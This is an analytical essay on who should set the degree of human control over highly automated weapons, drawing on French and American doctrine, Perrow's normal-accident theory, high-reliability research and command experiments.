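# Who sets the degree of control over highly automated weapons: subsidiarity and supervision in military command

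## Subsidiarity, supervision and the weapons in question

Much military doctrine concerns how far up the hierarchy a decision should go. Subsidiarity means that a superior leaves each decision to the lowest level of command able to take it well. Under supervision, a person or level above the one that acts keeps some control by monitoring the action, approving it or stepping in. Weapons whose software can select and engage targets make it harder to balance the two, because the software now handles part of what a subordinate used to decide, under settings that somebody chose beforehand.

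In paragraph 116 of its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (29 April 2021), the French Defense Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, wrote that subsidiarity still applies to such weapons. It conceded that a tension with supervision seems to remain, since higher levels want greater control of technically complex systems. Its answer was that "the command" continues to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context, as it does for weapons already in service.

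A brigade (a formation of a few thousand soldiers) might have a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. Someone must decide whether an operator has to confirm each strike, which kinds of vehicle the software may attack, and where and for how long it may do so. These settings make up the munition's degree of control, meaning how much of selecting and engaging targets requires a human decision and how tightly the rest is limited. In the committee's view, the settings could be tight over a village and loose over an empty plain on the same day.

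The committee left the choice with commanders rather than the manufacturer or the machine, and did not recommend one fixed rule, such as that only a general may order the use of such a weapon. It insisted that an "autonomous" system does not make its own rules, because "behind software, there are human beings".

Paragraph 116 does not specify whether "the command" means the defence staff in Paris, the theatre commander or the brigade's own commander. The committee also offered no test by which that person should choose. The only reason it gave for closer control is technical complexity, which is a weaker reason than it looks because a general is not obviously better placed to understand a complicated munition than the sergeant who trained on it. The committee came closest to a test later in the opinion, where it described considering the impact of a software function together with the level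 of supervision over it. Functions with a strong impact and little supervision need the most extensive technical qualification. But this is guidance for the people who test software, and it does not establish which rank should hold a decision.

### Command, control and the mission order

The chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders pass down and reports pass up. In France it begins with the President and the government, under whose authority military leaders answer for what the forces do. A commander can delegate along this line. The French joint glossary defines delegation as giving a lower commander "a clearly determined part of his authority".

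With these weapons, command is separate from control, though people usually treat the two as one phrase. Joey Gagnard, in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making. He argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command, and that all responsibility for the mission stays with the commander. The French committee's vocabulary reflects a similar distinction. A commander delegates authority to another commander but only assigns tasks to a weapon, because a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility.

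Whether a superior hands down a decision is a separate question from how he does it. He can prescribe the steps in detailed orders, or he can use mission command, stating the aim and the limits and letting the subordinate choose how to act. Mission command descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "tactics by assigned task". Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, trace its origin to the limited communications of the time, with which no commander could realistically send explicit orders throughout a battle.

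American forces now use "mission command" in two senses. In joint doctrine, it is one way of commanding among several, suited to units that have lost contact with their superiors. The US Army treats it as an entire philosophy of command. Hill and Niemi, one a professor at the US Army War College and the other an army colonel, think the Army is wrong. They argue that military history does not show that decentralised armies generally win, because the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked only if nobody inside the formation made independent decisions. They would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time to affect the outcome, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from it.

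Subsidiarity is less neutral than this, because it presumes that decisions should be made at a lower level unless there is a reason to keep them higher up. The word is more familiar from European Union law, where it expresses a similar preference for action by member states over action by the Union. The French forces' official concept of employment lists nine factors of operational superiority, and the first, command performance, rests on subsidiarity.

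Subsidiarity bears on whether the brigade commander or the division above him should choose the munition's settings, while mission command bears on the form of the division's order. The division can tell the brigade to keep enemy tanks from a bridge until nightfall, or it can dictate the search area and the minute of launch. The munition itself cannot receive a mission order in the full sense. A captain ordered to hold the bridge uses judgment to fill the gaps in his orders, but software needs explicit limits. So a brigade commander who is under mission command himself may still have to give the munition something much closer to detailed orders.

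### American and French definitions

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon's category depends on who selects the target. There are three terms to keep apart:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still track them, rank them, time the shot and home in.
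- An autonomous weapon, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Writers outside the Pentagon often call this human-supervised, or "human on the loop".

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped the word "human", which came before "operator" in the 2012 version. The change has little effect on the meaning, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human "in the loop" to approve each strike. The belief that it does is a more common misreading. The department requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment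 over the use of force", but it has never specified what level is appropriate.

Much then depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case close to the one used here. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's selection does little to determine which tanks are attacked, and it is doubtful whether the weapon is still semi-autonomous in anything but name.

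A weapon's category also depends on how a force chooses to operate it. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each strike. Just Security describes this as a possible autonomous weapon reportedly being operated as a semi-autonomous one. This supports the committee's claim that people set the degree of control, at least where the design leaves them the choice.

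The American wording dates from January 2023 and may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. One of the White House's aims for the update is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The French committee drew the line differently, between lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which France has renounced, and partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS). It defined a LAWS as a weapon whose programming lets it change its own operating rules, especially those on engaging targets, and go beyond the framework set for its use. Such a weapon could compute a decision to act without any human commander having assessed the situation. With a PALWS, commanders assess the situation and can then, on their own responsibility, assign the weapon critical tasks,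 including identification and engagement, within limits of time and space and under certain conditions. A PALWS must also have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders abandoning their duties to assess the situation and report.

The American test is who picks the target, and the French test is whether the weapon can operate outside the framework its commanders set. The table applies both tests to the brigade's munition. The French column is an interpretation, since the committee chose not to examine weapons case by case.

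| How the brigade sets the munition | American category | French category |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one tank on a screen and orders the strike | Semi-autonomous | Remotely operated or supervised |
| An operator marks one formation; software chooses the order and moment of attack | Semi-autonomous | PALWS |
| Software may attack any tank in a set area for thirty minutes; an operator can abort | Operator-supervised autonomous | PALWS |
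| The same, with no link to the operator after launch | Autonomous | PALWS, given built-in safeguards |
| Software can enlarge the area or add kinds of target without human approval | Autonomous | LAWS |

PALWS is a wide category that includes both a munition that an operator has pointed at one formation and a munition that searches on its own. That difference is most of what a worried superior would care about. A commander who knows only that a weapon is a PALWS therefore knows that it is permissible in principle, but very little about how to control it.

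The terminology can also mislead. The French joint doctrine centre uses "semi-autonomous" for a system that carries out its assigned tasks without human intervention, under programming that only humans can alter. Such a munition may well be autonomous in the American sense. The committee acknowledged that the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise calls "autonomous" some of the systems that the French centre calls "semi-autonomous".

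An obvious objection is that France has given up something nobody wanted and thereby legitimised the weapons that armies are actually buying. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who sat on the committee, calls this a legitimate concern in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* and names existing loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, as possible PALWS. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that the acceptability of a PALWS depends on conditions, so the distinction focuses debate on the weapons that matter. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies almost entirely on the conditions. The committee also made its own boundary less strict by declining to rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications brought an advantage that commanders could accept, so it wanted technical and organisational safeguards to mark the line.

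The distinction has since become state policy. France (2024), in a submission to the United Nations, proposed prohibiting weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating partially autonomous ones. It added that how well people need to understand such a weapon depends on "their role and level of responsibilities". This comes a little closer than paragraph 116 to treating control as varying by rank, but it still doesn't assign decisions to any rank.

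The committee excluded decision-support software from its opinion, reasoning that such software is not lethal in itself. If a program at brigade headquarters ranks the vehicles that reconnaissance drones have filmed, and an operator sends the munition at the first on the list, the opinion does not cover the program, even though the program may have influenced the choice of target more than anything in the munition did.

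### Release, engagement and the people who set the control

Release authority is the right to order the use of a type of weapon, while engagement authority is the right to order fire at a particular target. A division commander can keep release authority and leave engagement authority to a lieutenant who can see the target. The American directive makes a roughly similar distinction, listing separately those who authorise a weapon's use, those who direct its use and those who operate it.

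With a semi-autonomous munition, both rights have a clear holder. The division releases the weapon, and the operator, or an officer beside him, chooses the tank. Once the brigade lets the munition search for itself, nobody exercises engagement authority over the tank it hits. Whoever ordered the launch has in effect approved in advance every engagement allowed by the limits written into the mission. A supervising operator can still veto an engagement, but this is a weaker power than choosing the target and is useful only if he has time to use it. A superior who wants a say over targets must then get it through the release order and the mission's limits.

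Many people could have a hand in the degree of control of the brigade's munition. In a French force they would include:

- the President, the government and the armed forces minister, who decide what kinds of weapon the country will have;
- procurement officials and engineers, who determine which controls exist at all (no one can abort an attack if the munition has no link);
- the chief of staff of the service, who decides to commission the weapon after seeking the opinion of the chief of the defence staff;
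- the authors of its employment doctrine, who settle how it fits into the chain of command;
- the commander who issues the operation order, which lays down who is responsible for opening fire in that theatre and on that mission;
- the division and brigade commanders, who can narrow the area, the duration and the permitted targets;
- the officer who orders the launch;
- the operator, who enters the settings, watches the screen and may be able to call the attack off.

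In the United States, senior Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

A brigade commander can usually tighten the settings on his own authority, for example by demanding confirmation of every strike, but has less freedom to loosen them. American combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a function, need specific approval to use a weapon in ways that are not exempt from senior review. The French committee would let commanders modify a mission, but it wanted a regulated technical and operational process before anyone changed a weapon's field of employment.

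## What pulls decisions up the chain of command and what pushes them down

### The upward pull

A division commander may want more say over a brigade's loitering munition than he would have under subsidiarity. Perhaps only his own staff understand the weapon, or he fears what one bad strike would do to the campaign. He may also want more say simply because he can watch the drone's video.

The most natural reading of the French committee's remark about technically complex systems is that expertise is scarce. When a weapon is new, few people know how its software behaves in heavy rain, among civilian lorries or after an update, and an army cannot put one of them in every company. If only the division has these specialists, referring decisions to the division puts them before people who understand the weapon. A study by Altamimi, Liu and Jimenez of how American city governments reorganised in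 the budget crisis after the 2007–2009 recession offers some support for this. According to the summary in *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025), neither full centralisation nor full decentralisation worked well, and a moderate lean towards the centre suited disruptive changes such as adopting new technology.

City budgets are a poor analogy for targeting, though, and a division can share its expertise by sending a technician to the brigade or putting what he knows into a checklist. So a shortage of experts is a good reason to keep decisions at a higher level while a weapon is coming into service, but a much weaker one once crews have trained on it. Organisation theory doesn't clearly favour centralisation either. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed*, an essay from a British staff course for majors, draws on contingency theory, which holds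 that the right structure depends on an organisation's circumstances. In the version it takes from a scholar named Grauer, size calls for more layers of hierarchy, an uncertain environment calls for decentralisation, and more sophisticated technology calls for both.

As wars have become smaller, leaders have grown more afraid that a single error could have strategic effects. Payne argues in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that limited conflicts and publics thought to be risk-averse have made leaders sensitive to events that a general would once have left to a captain. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) point out in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* that in Afghanistan the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets for operations that a squad or platoon carried out.

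This reason is better than the first. Senior commanders answer to allies and ministers, and they know things about the wider campaign that a platoon leader doesn't. But this is a stronger argument for letting them decide which kinds of target are too sensitive to strike than for letting them choose each shot, since a general can misread a blurred picture too. Software adds a new reason to check settings centrally, even in a force that leaves the launch to a lieutenant. A faulty setting can repeat a mistake in every munition that carries it, whereas a sergeant who mistakes a tractor for a tank makes one mistake.

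Networks give senior commanders the means to pull decisions up the chain of command. Simonetti, an Italian marine officer, and Tripodi compare the German 7th Panzer Division's advance through France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division's march through Iraq in 2003. The German division had wide freedom of decision, and nobody could have controlled it in detail from the rear. The whole chain of command watched the US division from afar, and it kept its freedom only because the levels above chose not to intervene. In 2014, the commander of US Army Africa supervised a drone strike in Somalia from a command post in Italy. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a commander with links like these stops coaching his subordinates and starts moving them like chess pieces.

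British officers call this kind of interference the "long screwdriver". Payne doubts that it happens as often as their complaints suggest, because a senior commander cannot watch many units at once. He suspects that subordinates often pass over the best option because somebody might be watching. If so, a division could pull decisions up without giving any orders, and its commander might sincerely believe that he had delegated them.

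### Reaction time, local knowledge and jamming

Referring a decision upward takes time, and air defence may allow very little. As an illustration, suppose a battery detects a missile 25 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. The crew needs 30 seconds to identify it and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, which leaves 28 seconds. If getting an answer from the next level up takes 20 seconds, the battery can ask once, with 8 seconds to spare. If the commander at that level must ask his own superior, the two referrals take 40 seconds, which is too long.

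The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Time to impact | Left after identification and interceptor flight | 20-second referrals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 25 km, flying at 300 m/s | 83 s | 28 s | 1 |
| Detected at 28.5 km, flying at 300 m/s | 95 s | 40 s | 2 |
| Detected at 25 km, flying at 400 m/s | 62 s | 7 s | 0 |
| Detected at 25 km, flying at 600 m/s | 42 s | None; 13 s short | 0 |

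With another 3.5 km of warning, the crew has time for a second referral. If the missile flies a third faster, there is no time for even one, and at double the speed the crew has to fire before it can finish its own identification. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume that an interception at the last moment is good enough and that the superior is free to answer. If two batteries ask him at once and he takes the requests in turn, the second gets its answer after 40 seconds, which is 12 seconds too late.

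A loitering munition that can circle for thirty minutes is different because it leaves time, in principle, to refer many questions to headquarters. A brigade commander who wants to launch it without asking therefore needs some reason other than speed. His target may drive off while he waits, but he would lose an opportunity rather than a ship or a battery.

Local knowledge gives a commander a better reason to delegate. David Marquet, a retired US Navy captain, calls centralisation "pushing information to authority" and decentralisation "pushing authority to information", and *You centralize so that you can decentralize* repeats both phrases. Networks have made it much easier to push information upward, but what gets through is mostly what a sensor can collect. A company commander may know that the farmer on the hill moves his machinery at dusk, or that the enemy has been leaving wrecked tanks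 out as decoys. He may not think to report either until somebody asks.

Communications can also fail. In the Falklands in 1982, the commander of 3 Commando Brigade had insecure radios, so he gave his battalion commanders mission orders in person before each battle. Despite better radios, both sides in Ukraine have struggled to communicate because transmissions overcrowd the radio spectrum, as *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed* notes. By June 2023 Ukrainian forces had also destroyed several Russian army, corps and divisional headquarters. A commander can move his headquarters back to protect it, but he then depends more on links that the enemy can jam.

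For attack drones, jamming matters most at the end of the flight. A pilot who steers by video tends to lose the picture as the drone drops low and nears the enemy's jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the picture is still good, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, even without a link. Some Ukrainian drones also carry fairly simple AI that can tell a T-72 tank from a T-90.

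Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definitions, but once the link drops, neither its pilot nor anyone above him can call off the attack. The essay describes the equipment but doesn't name the rank that authorises this handover to software. Whoever authorises it has to do so while the link still works, and a superior who insisted on approving every target would use up part of the short period in which the pilot has a clear picture. In practice the permission probably has to be a standing one, given with the mission order or with the drone itself.

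Somebody also has to decide in advance what the drone does if it loses sight of its target behind a tree. It could crash harmlessly, continue to the last known position or look for a similar vehicle nearby. Looking for a similar vehicle would make it an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

### Perrow's dilemma

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems, no compromise between the upward and downward pressures on decisions works. He began developing the argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will almost inevitably have a major accident over time, whatever its operators do about safety.

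*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that nobody planned or expected, and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It defines tight coupling as dependence between parts so close that a change in one quickly alters the rest. A loosely coupled system has slack, so it can absorb a failure while people work out what has happened.

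Perrow argued that complex systems need decentralised judgment. Trouble in them often starts as an odd reading in one corner, and the people nearest to it are best placed to notice. They need freedom to investigate and to depart from the written procedure, because whoever wrote it did not foresee this combination of faults. Tight coupling, he argued, calls for central control, because there is no time to investigate and a sensible local repair may do harm elsewhere. Operators have to carry out, immediately and without argument, a response prepared in advance by someone with a view of the whole system.

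| Interactions | Coupling | Perrow's examples | Where authority should sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loose | Most manufacturing | Either; those in charge tend to prefer the centre |
| Simple | Tight | Dams, rail transport | At the centre |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, research firms | Close to the work |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants | Both at once, which he thought impossible |

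The last row presents a dilemma because an organisation can drill a crew to obey instantly or train it to doubt what the instruments show and look for another explanation, but Perrow thought it could not do both with the same people. They would have to know in the first moments of an emergency which kind of emergency they were in. Partly centralising control doesn't solve this problem, since the crew may still be too slow for a tightly coupled system and too obedient for a complex one.

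Perrow recommended abandoning a technology when its possible harm was catastrophic. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) makes a less drastic proposal, which is to break complex systems into units connected by monitored links and accept the inefficiency. His *Normal Accidents*, in The Montreal Review, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe but two or more failures still interact and cascade. On that definition, neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident.

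### The high-reliability reply

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, looked for organisations that ran dangerous operations with few disasters, and called them high-reliability organisations. They studied two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They reported that an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, because it can centralise one thing and decentralise another.

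In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, Weick (1987) argued that culture centralises the premises of decisions, meaning the goals, assumptions and standards from which people reason. He also recommended better communication and appropriate delegation. People who have absorbed the same premises through training and shared stories can decide separately and still act consistently. Authority over a problem can then move to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank, and move back afterwards. On the aircraft carriers La Porte and Consolini described, even the lowest-ranking seaman could abort a landing. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they had solved it or someone better able to solve it took over.

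Perrow himself made a similar point in a 1977 article on bureaucracy, which *You centralize so that you can decentralize* quotes: "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing." So the two sides agree that rules set at the centre can make local discretion safer, but disagree about whether this still works when something nobody imagined goes wrong in a complex, tightly coupled system.

Dulac and colleagues, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think the high-reliability cases cannot settle that, because the organisations had neither of Perrow's properties. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The high-reliability researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights. Two of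 them, La Porte and Consolini, wrote that the people they studied had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity.

The seaman's authority was also narrow. He could abort a landing but not order one, and the conditions for aborting were fairly simple. Wider discretion can be dangerous where local decisions interact. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices combined. Dulac and colleagues also doubt that peacetime reliability carries over into combat, and cite the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

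They are nearly as critical of Perrow. They think he was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (spare parts and duplicate checks), which does add complexity. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. This correction seems important to me because it treats coupling as something people choose.

### The dilemma applied to automated weapons

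A single loitering munition over an empty plain belongs near the top of Perrow's table. It is loosely coupled, because it can circle or turn away, and it interacts with little else. Perrow's theory leaves the force free to centralise control of such a weapon or not, but he warns that senior people tend to centralise when given the choice. A headquarters that describes its wish for control as a technical necessity may therefore be expressing a preference.

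An air-defence network is much closer to the bottom row. Radars, identification signals and launchers in several places feed one another, so one wrong track can mislead many crews, and they have only seconds to discover the error. A crew has to fire as drilled but also notice that an apparent missile may be a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. American Patriot crews faced similar confusion in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft.

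Changing the degree of control can move a weapon from one row to another. When an operator must confirm each strike, the pause gives the system slack. Removing the confirmation tightens the coupling, and letting munitions pass target identifications to one another adds complexity. A swarm in which one drone's misidentification sends eleven others after the same bus is both tightly coupled and complex, even though each drone is simple. Commanders can loosen the arrangement again by giving each munition its own area, as air traffic control does with sectors, or by requiring a human check before one drone acts on another's identification. That check would be a monitored link in Perrow's sense. It slows the attack somewhat, so a force may be tempted to remove it against a fast opponent.

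Adding a second computer to check the first may help less than it seems. Dulac and colleagues describe how the Mars Polar Lander's software mistook a spurious signal from the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines during the descent. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Targeting software could fail in the same way if its designers had defined a tank too broadly, and a duplicate program built to the same definition would make the same mistake.

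The high-reliability model only partly fits automated weapons. Centralising the premises is unusually easy, because a division can load identical limits into every munition without the years of training that Weick's crews needed. But a munition cannot detect that its premises have stopped being true. A gunner who has learned that vehicles on this road belong to the enemy may hesitate when he sees children climbing out of one, whereas software without a rule about children would continue the attack. The decision can move to whoever knows most only if that is a human with a working link and enough time.

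The carrier rule that a junior may stop an action but not start one is more promising. For the brigade's munition, it would mean that any member of the crew, or an observer near the target, could call off an attack, but only a higher level could launch the munition or widen its search. On a carrier, an aborted landing normally means that the pilot flies round and tries again. With the munition, a wrong abort usually means losing the munition and missing the target. The rule is riskier in air defence, because a junior who wrongly stops an engagement may let a real missile through.

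### What the command experiments measured

The debate so far rests on case studies and argument. In the 2000s, military researchers tried to compare forms of organisation in the laboratory by having teams play ELICIT, a computer game in which players piece together a fictitious terrorist plot. For *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, Leweling and Nissen (2007) ran 16 sessions at the US Naval Postgraduate School with 68 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students with military or government service. Each session had places for 17 players.

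The game divided 68 clues among the players over the first ten minutes so that nobody could solve the plot alone. They had to work out who would attack, what the target was, and where and when the attack would happen. They could not talk, but they could send clues to one another or post them on shared screens. In the hierarchy, one leader had four sub-leaders, each with three analysts and one of the four questions. Everyone except the overall leader could use only the screen for their own question. The "edge" teams had no appointed leader, and every player could use every screen. Their name comes from the idea of moving knowledge and power to the edges of an organisation.

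Leweling and Nissen scored speed from 0 to 1, where 0 was the slowest time in any session (3,896 seconds). Edge players averaged 0.47, or roughly 34 minutes, and hierarchy players averaged 0.33, or roughly 44 minutes, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.69 for edge players and 0.66 for hierarchy players, and that difference could easily be chance.

The edge teams' speed advantage came almost entirely from the half of the sessions in which players could also exchange written "postcards" giving their current theory of the plot. In those sessions, the edge teams' speed score was about 0.47 and the hierarchy's was 0.25. Without postcards, both scored about 0.47. The postcards made both kinds of team more accurate but slowed only the hierarchy. Even this comparison is shaky, because the two groups that played without postcards were made up of different kinds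 of people. The edge group was mainly doctoral students, while the hierarchy was mainly students with special-operations or intelligence backgrounds.

The experimenters also changed two things at once, because their hierarchy both concentrated authority and restricted what most members could see. A modern brigade might keep a strict chain of command and give everyone the same map. The experiment cannot show how such a brigade would compare with a leaderless team. Its players also had most of an hour, so the results apply more to pooling scattered knowledge than to shooting down a missile.

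The results for groups that switched structure are more useful here. One group played two sessions as an edge team and then became a hierarchy. Its speed score fell from 0.50 to 0.15, about 22 minutes slower, then recovered in the next session. The group that switched the other way improved from 0.16 to 0.40 and then to 0.64. Practice may explain some of this, and so may chance, since only one group switched in each direction. Still, the results suggest that taking decisions back is harder than delegating them. A division commander who delegates the munition's settings and later takes them back, perhaps after a near miss, may get his slowest decisions when he is most worried.

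NATO researchers turned from searching for one best command structure to studying the ability to change structure, which they called command and control (C2) agility. According to NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* (2013), this requires commanders to recognise that a change in circumstances affects whether their approach is still appropriate, understand which approach now fits better, and be able to move to it. The group drew on past operations and simulation experiments, and concluded that NATO should pursue agility "with some urgency".

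Its model has five approaches, from conflicted, in which the parts of a force do not coordinate at all, through de-conflicted, coordinated and collaborative, to edge. Marco Manso, a Portuguese member of the group, analysed ELICIT experiments on them. In more networked approaches, members shared more information and awareness, and did more to fit their actions together without orders, which is called self-synchronisation. But the middle approach, coordinated C2, gave the most for the effort spent, a result he called surprising. Sharing everything with everyone takes effort, which would quickly burden a brigade with one radio operator and a dozen drones.

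The later *SAS 143 Plenary* keeps the premise that each kind of situation has an appropriate approach, and lists "non-human intelligent collaborators" as the topic of one subgroup. Agility is an attractive idea for automated weapons, but it requires somebody to notice that conditions have changed, and that person may be a lieutenant who has just lost his link to the division. He cannot then ask what authority he has, so the force needs to have agreed on it beforehand.

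### Whether software will centralise command

Simonetti and Tripodi think automation will pull decisions further up the chain of command. They use the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect software to centralise deciding by speeding up the other three steps. With a near-complete picture of the battlefield and a machine to consult like an oracle, political and strategic leaders may bypass both their own staffs and the commanders in the field. The operational level, which turns strategy into campaigns, could largely disappear.

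This forecast rests mainly on historical comparison, but it has a plausible mechanism. Commanders who received more information than they could handle used to have to enlarge their staff or delegate. *To What Extent Has the Theory and Practice of Military Command Changed* explains that AI may offer a third option, by letting a headquarters process far more information without more people. If overload and bad radios were the only reasons to delegate, this would remove much of the case for delegation.

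*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* makes the opposite case, arguing that forces should centralise more or less depending on the mission. AI can filter sensor data and identify threats for a tactical unit as well as for a headquarters, so it can give a junior leader a picture that once took a large staff to assemble. Armies with a long habit of delegation may be the best placed to use AI to empower subordinates rather than monitor them. The article also cites observers who credited Ukraine's early tactical successes to mission command, against a Russian army that relied on detailed orders.

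The same technology could serve either purpose, so much depends on habit and on who can see the displays. People under time pressure often accept a program's recommendation without examining it, a tendency known as automation bias. The article expects junior leaders to do this more as their confidence in the software grows, which is a problem for its own position. A lieutenant who approves whatever target the program ranks first has been delegated engagement authority on paper, but the choice is in effect made by whoever set the ranking, who may work several levels above him or for a contractor.

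Payne also argues from speed but reaches a different conclusion from Simonetti and Tripodi. He argues that fast tactical software will act before a senior commander can intervene, and that communicating with headquarters slows the software down, distorts messages and gives the enemy something to attack. He therefore expects decisions to move back towards the point of contact, where a machine will make them.

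These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different decisions. A president or theatre commander can keep release authority over a weapon while its software handles engagements too fast for anyone to approve. Control would then move up to senior leaders and down to software, which would not count as a lower level of command. The captains and brigade commanders in between, whom subsidiarity was supposed to favour, would lose control.

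Payne also sees a limit to governing such weapons by advance instructions. Commanders often discover what they want, and how much they will risk for it, only as events unfold. A brigade commander might set his munitions to attack any armoured vehicle near a bridge, then learn an hour later that the enemy crews are trying to surrender. If his link to the munitions is down, they will still follow his original instructions.

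## Limits set before fielding by defence ministries and legislatures

Defence ministries and legislatures decide whether a force may own a munition that searches for its own targets, and for what purposes, often years before a brigade commander enters his own limits for it. The United States publishes its procedure for these decisions in some detail, and in 2026 the White House and members of Congress both set out to change it.

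### How the American senior review works

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the longer version imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, but turned a poorly defined review into a procedure officials could follow.

The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design through to use in combat. The department excluded cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, and systems that are not weapons. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive also leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

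An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless it falls under an exemption. The first approval comes before formal development, roughly when a programme moves from proving the technology to engineering a product. Three people must agree: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each decision therefore rests with two civilians and one officer, any of whom can block the weapon. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and joint staff officers supports them.

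At the first approval, the officials have little more than a design and plans to examine. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area commanders and operators intended, and that it accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. By the second approval, the service must have demonstrated that its training, doctrine and displays work. Someone must be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

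The department defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the service acquired it. A service therefore cannot avoid the second approval by calling a drone a prototype and sending it to war, although it can use the drone in tests and exercises.

Most weapons never reach the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are weapons that autonomously apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The other exemptions cover supervised defence. An autonomous weapon can skip the review if an operator can step in, if its targets are equipment rather than people, and if it protects a crewed platform or an installation with people in it against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Some illustrative cases show where the line falls:

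| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that attacks only tanks an operator has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The same munition, with a mode for finding tanks itself | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
| The same gun, with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires an operator who can intervene |
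| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers equipment only |
| Jammer that disables hostile drones by itself | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic, against equipment |

An exemption removes only the senior review. The service must still test the weapon, have lawyers review it and take it through the ordinary acquisition process, and it must document why the exemption applies.

This lighter treatment of air defence is a little odd, because an air-defence network comes close to the combination that Perrow thought no organisation could manage. The Pentagon sorted weapons by what they attack and whether somebody can stop them, not by how their parts interact. There is a practical case for the exemption, since navies have used automated air-defence guns for decades and a crew under missile attack needs them. But it relies heavily on supervision by an operator who may have very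 little time for it.

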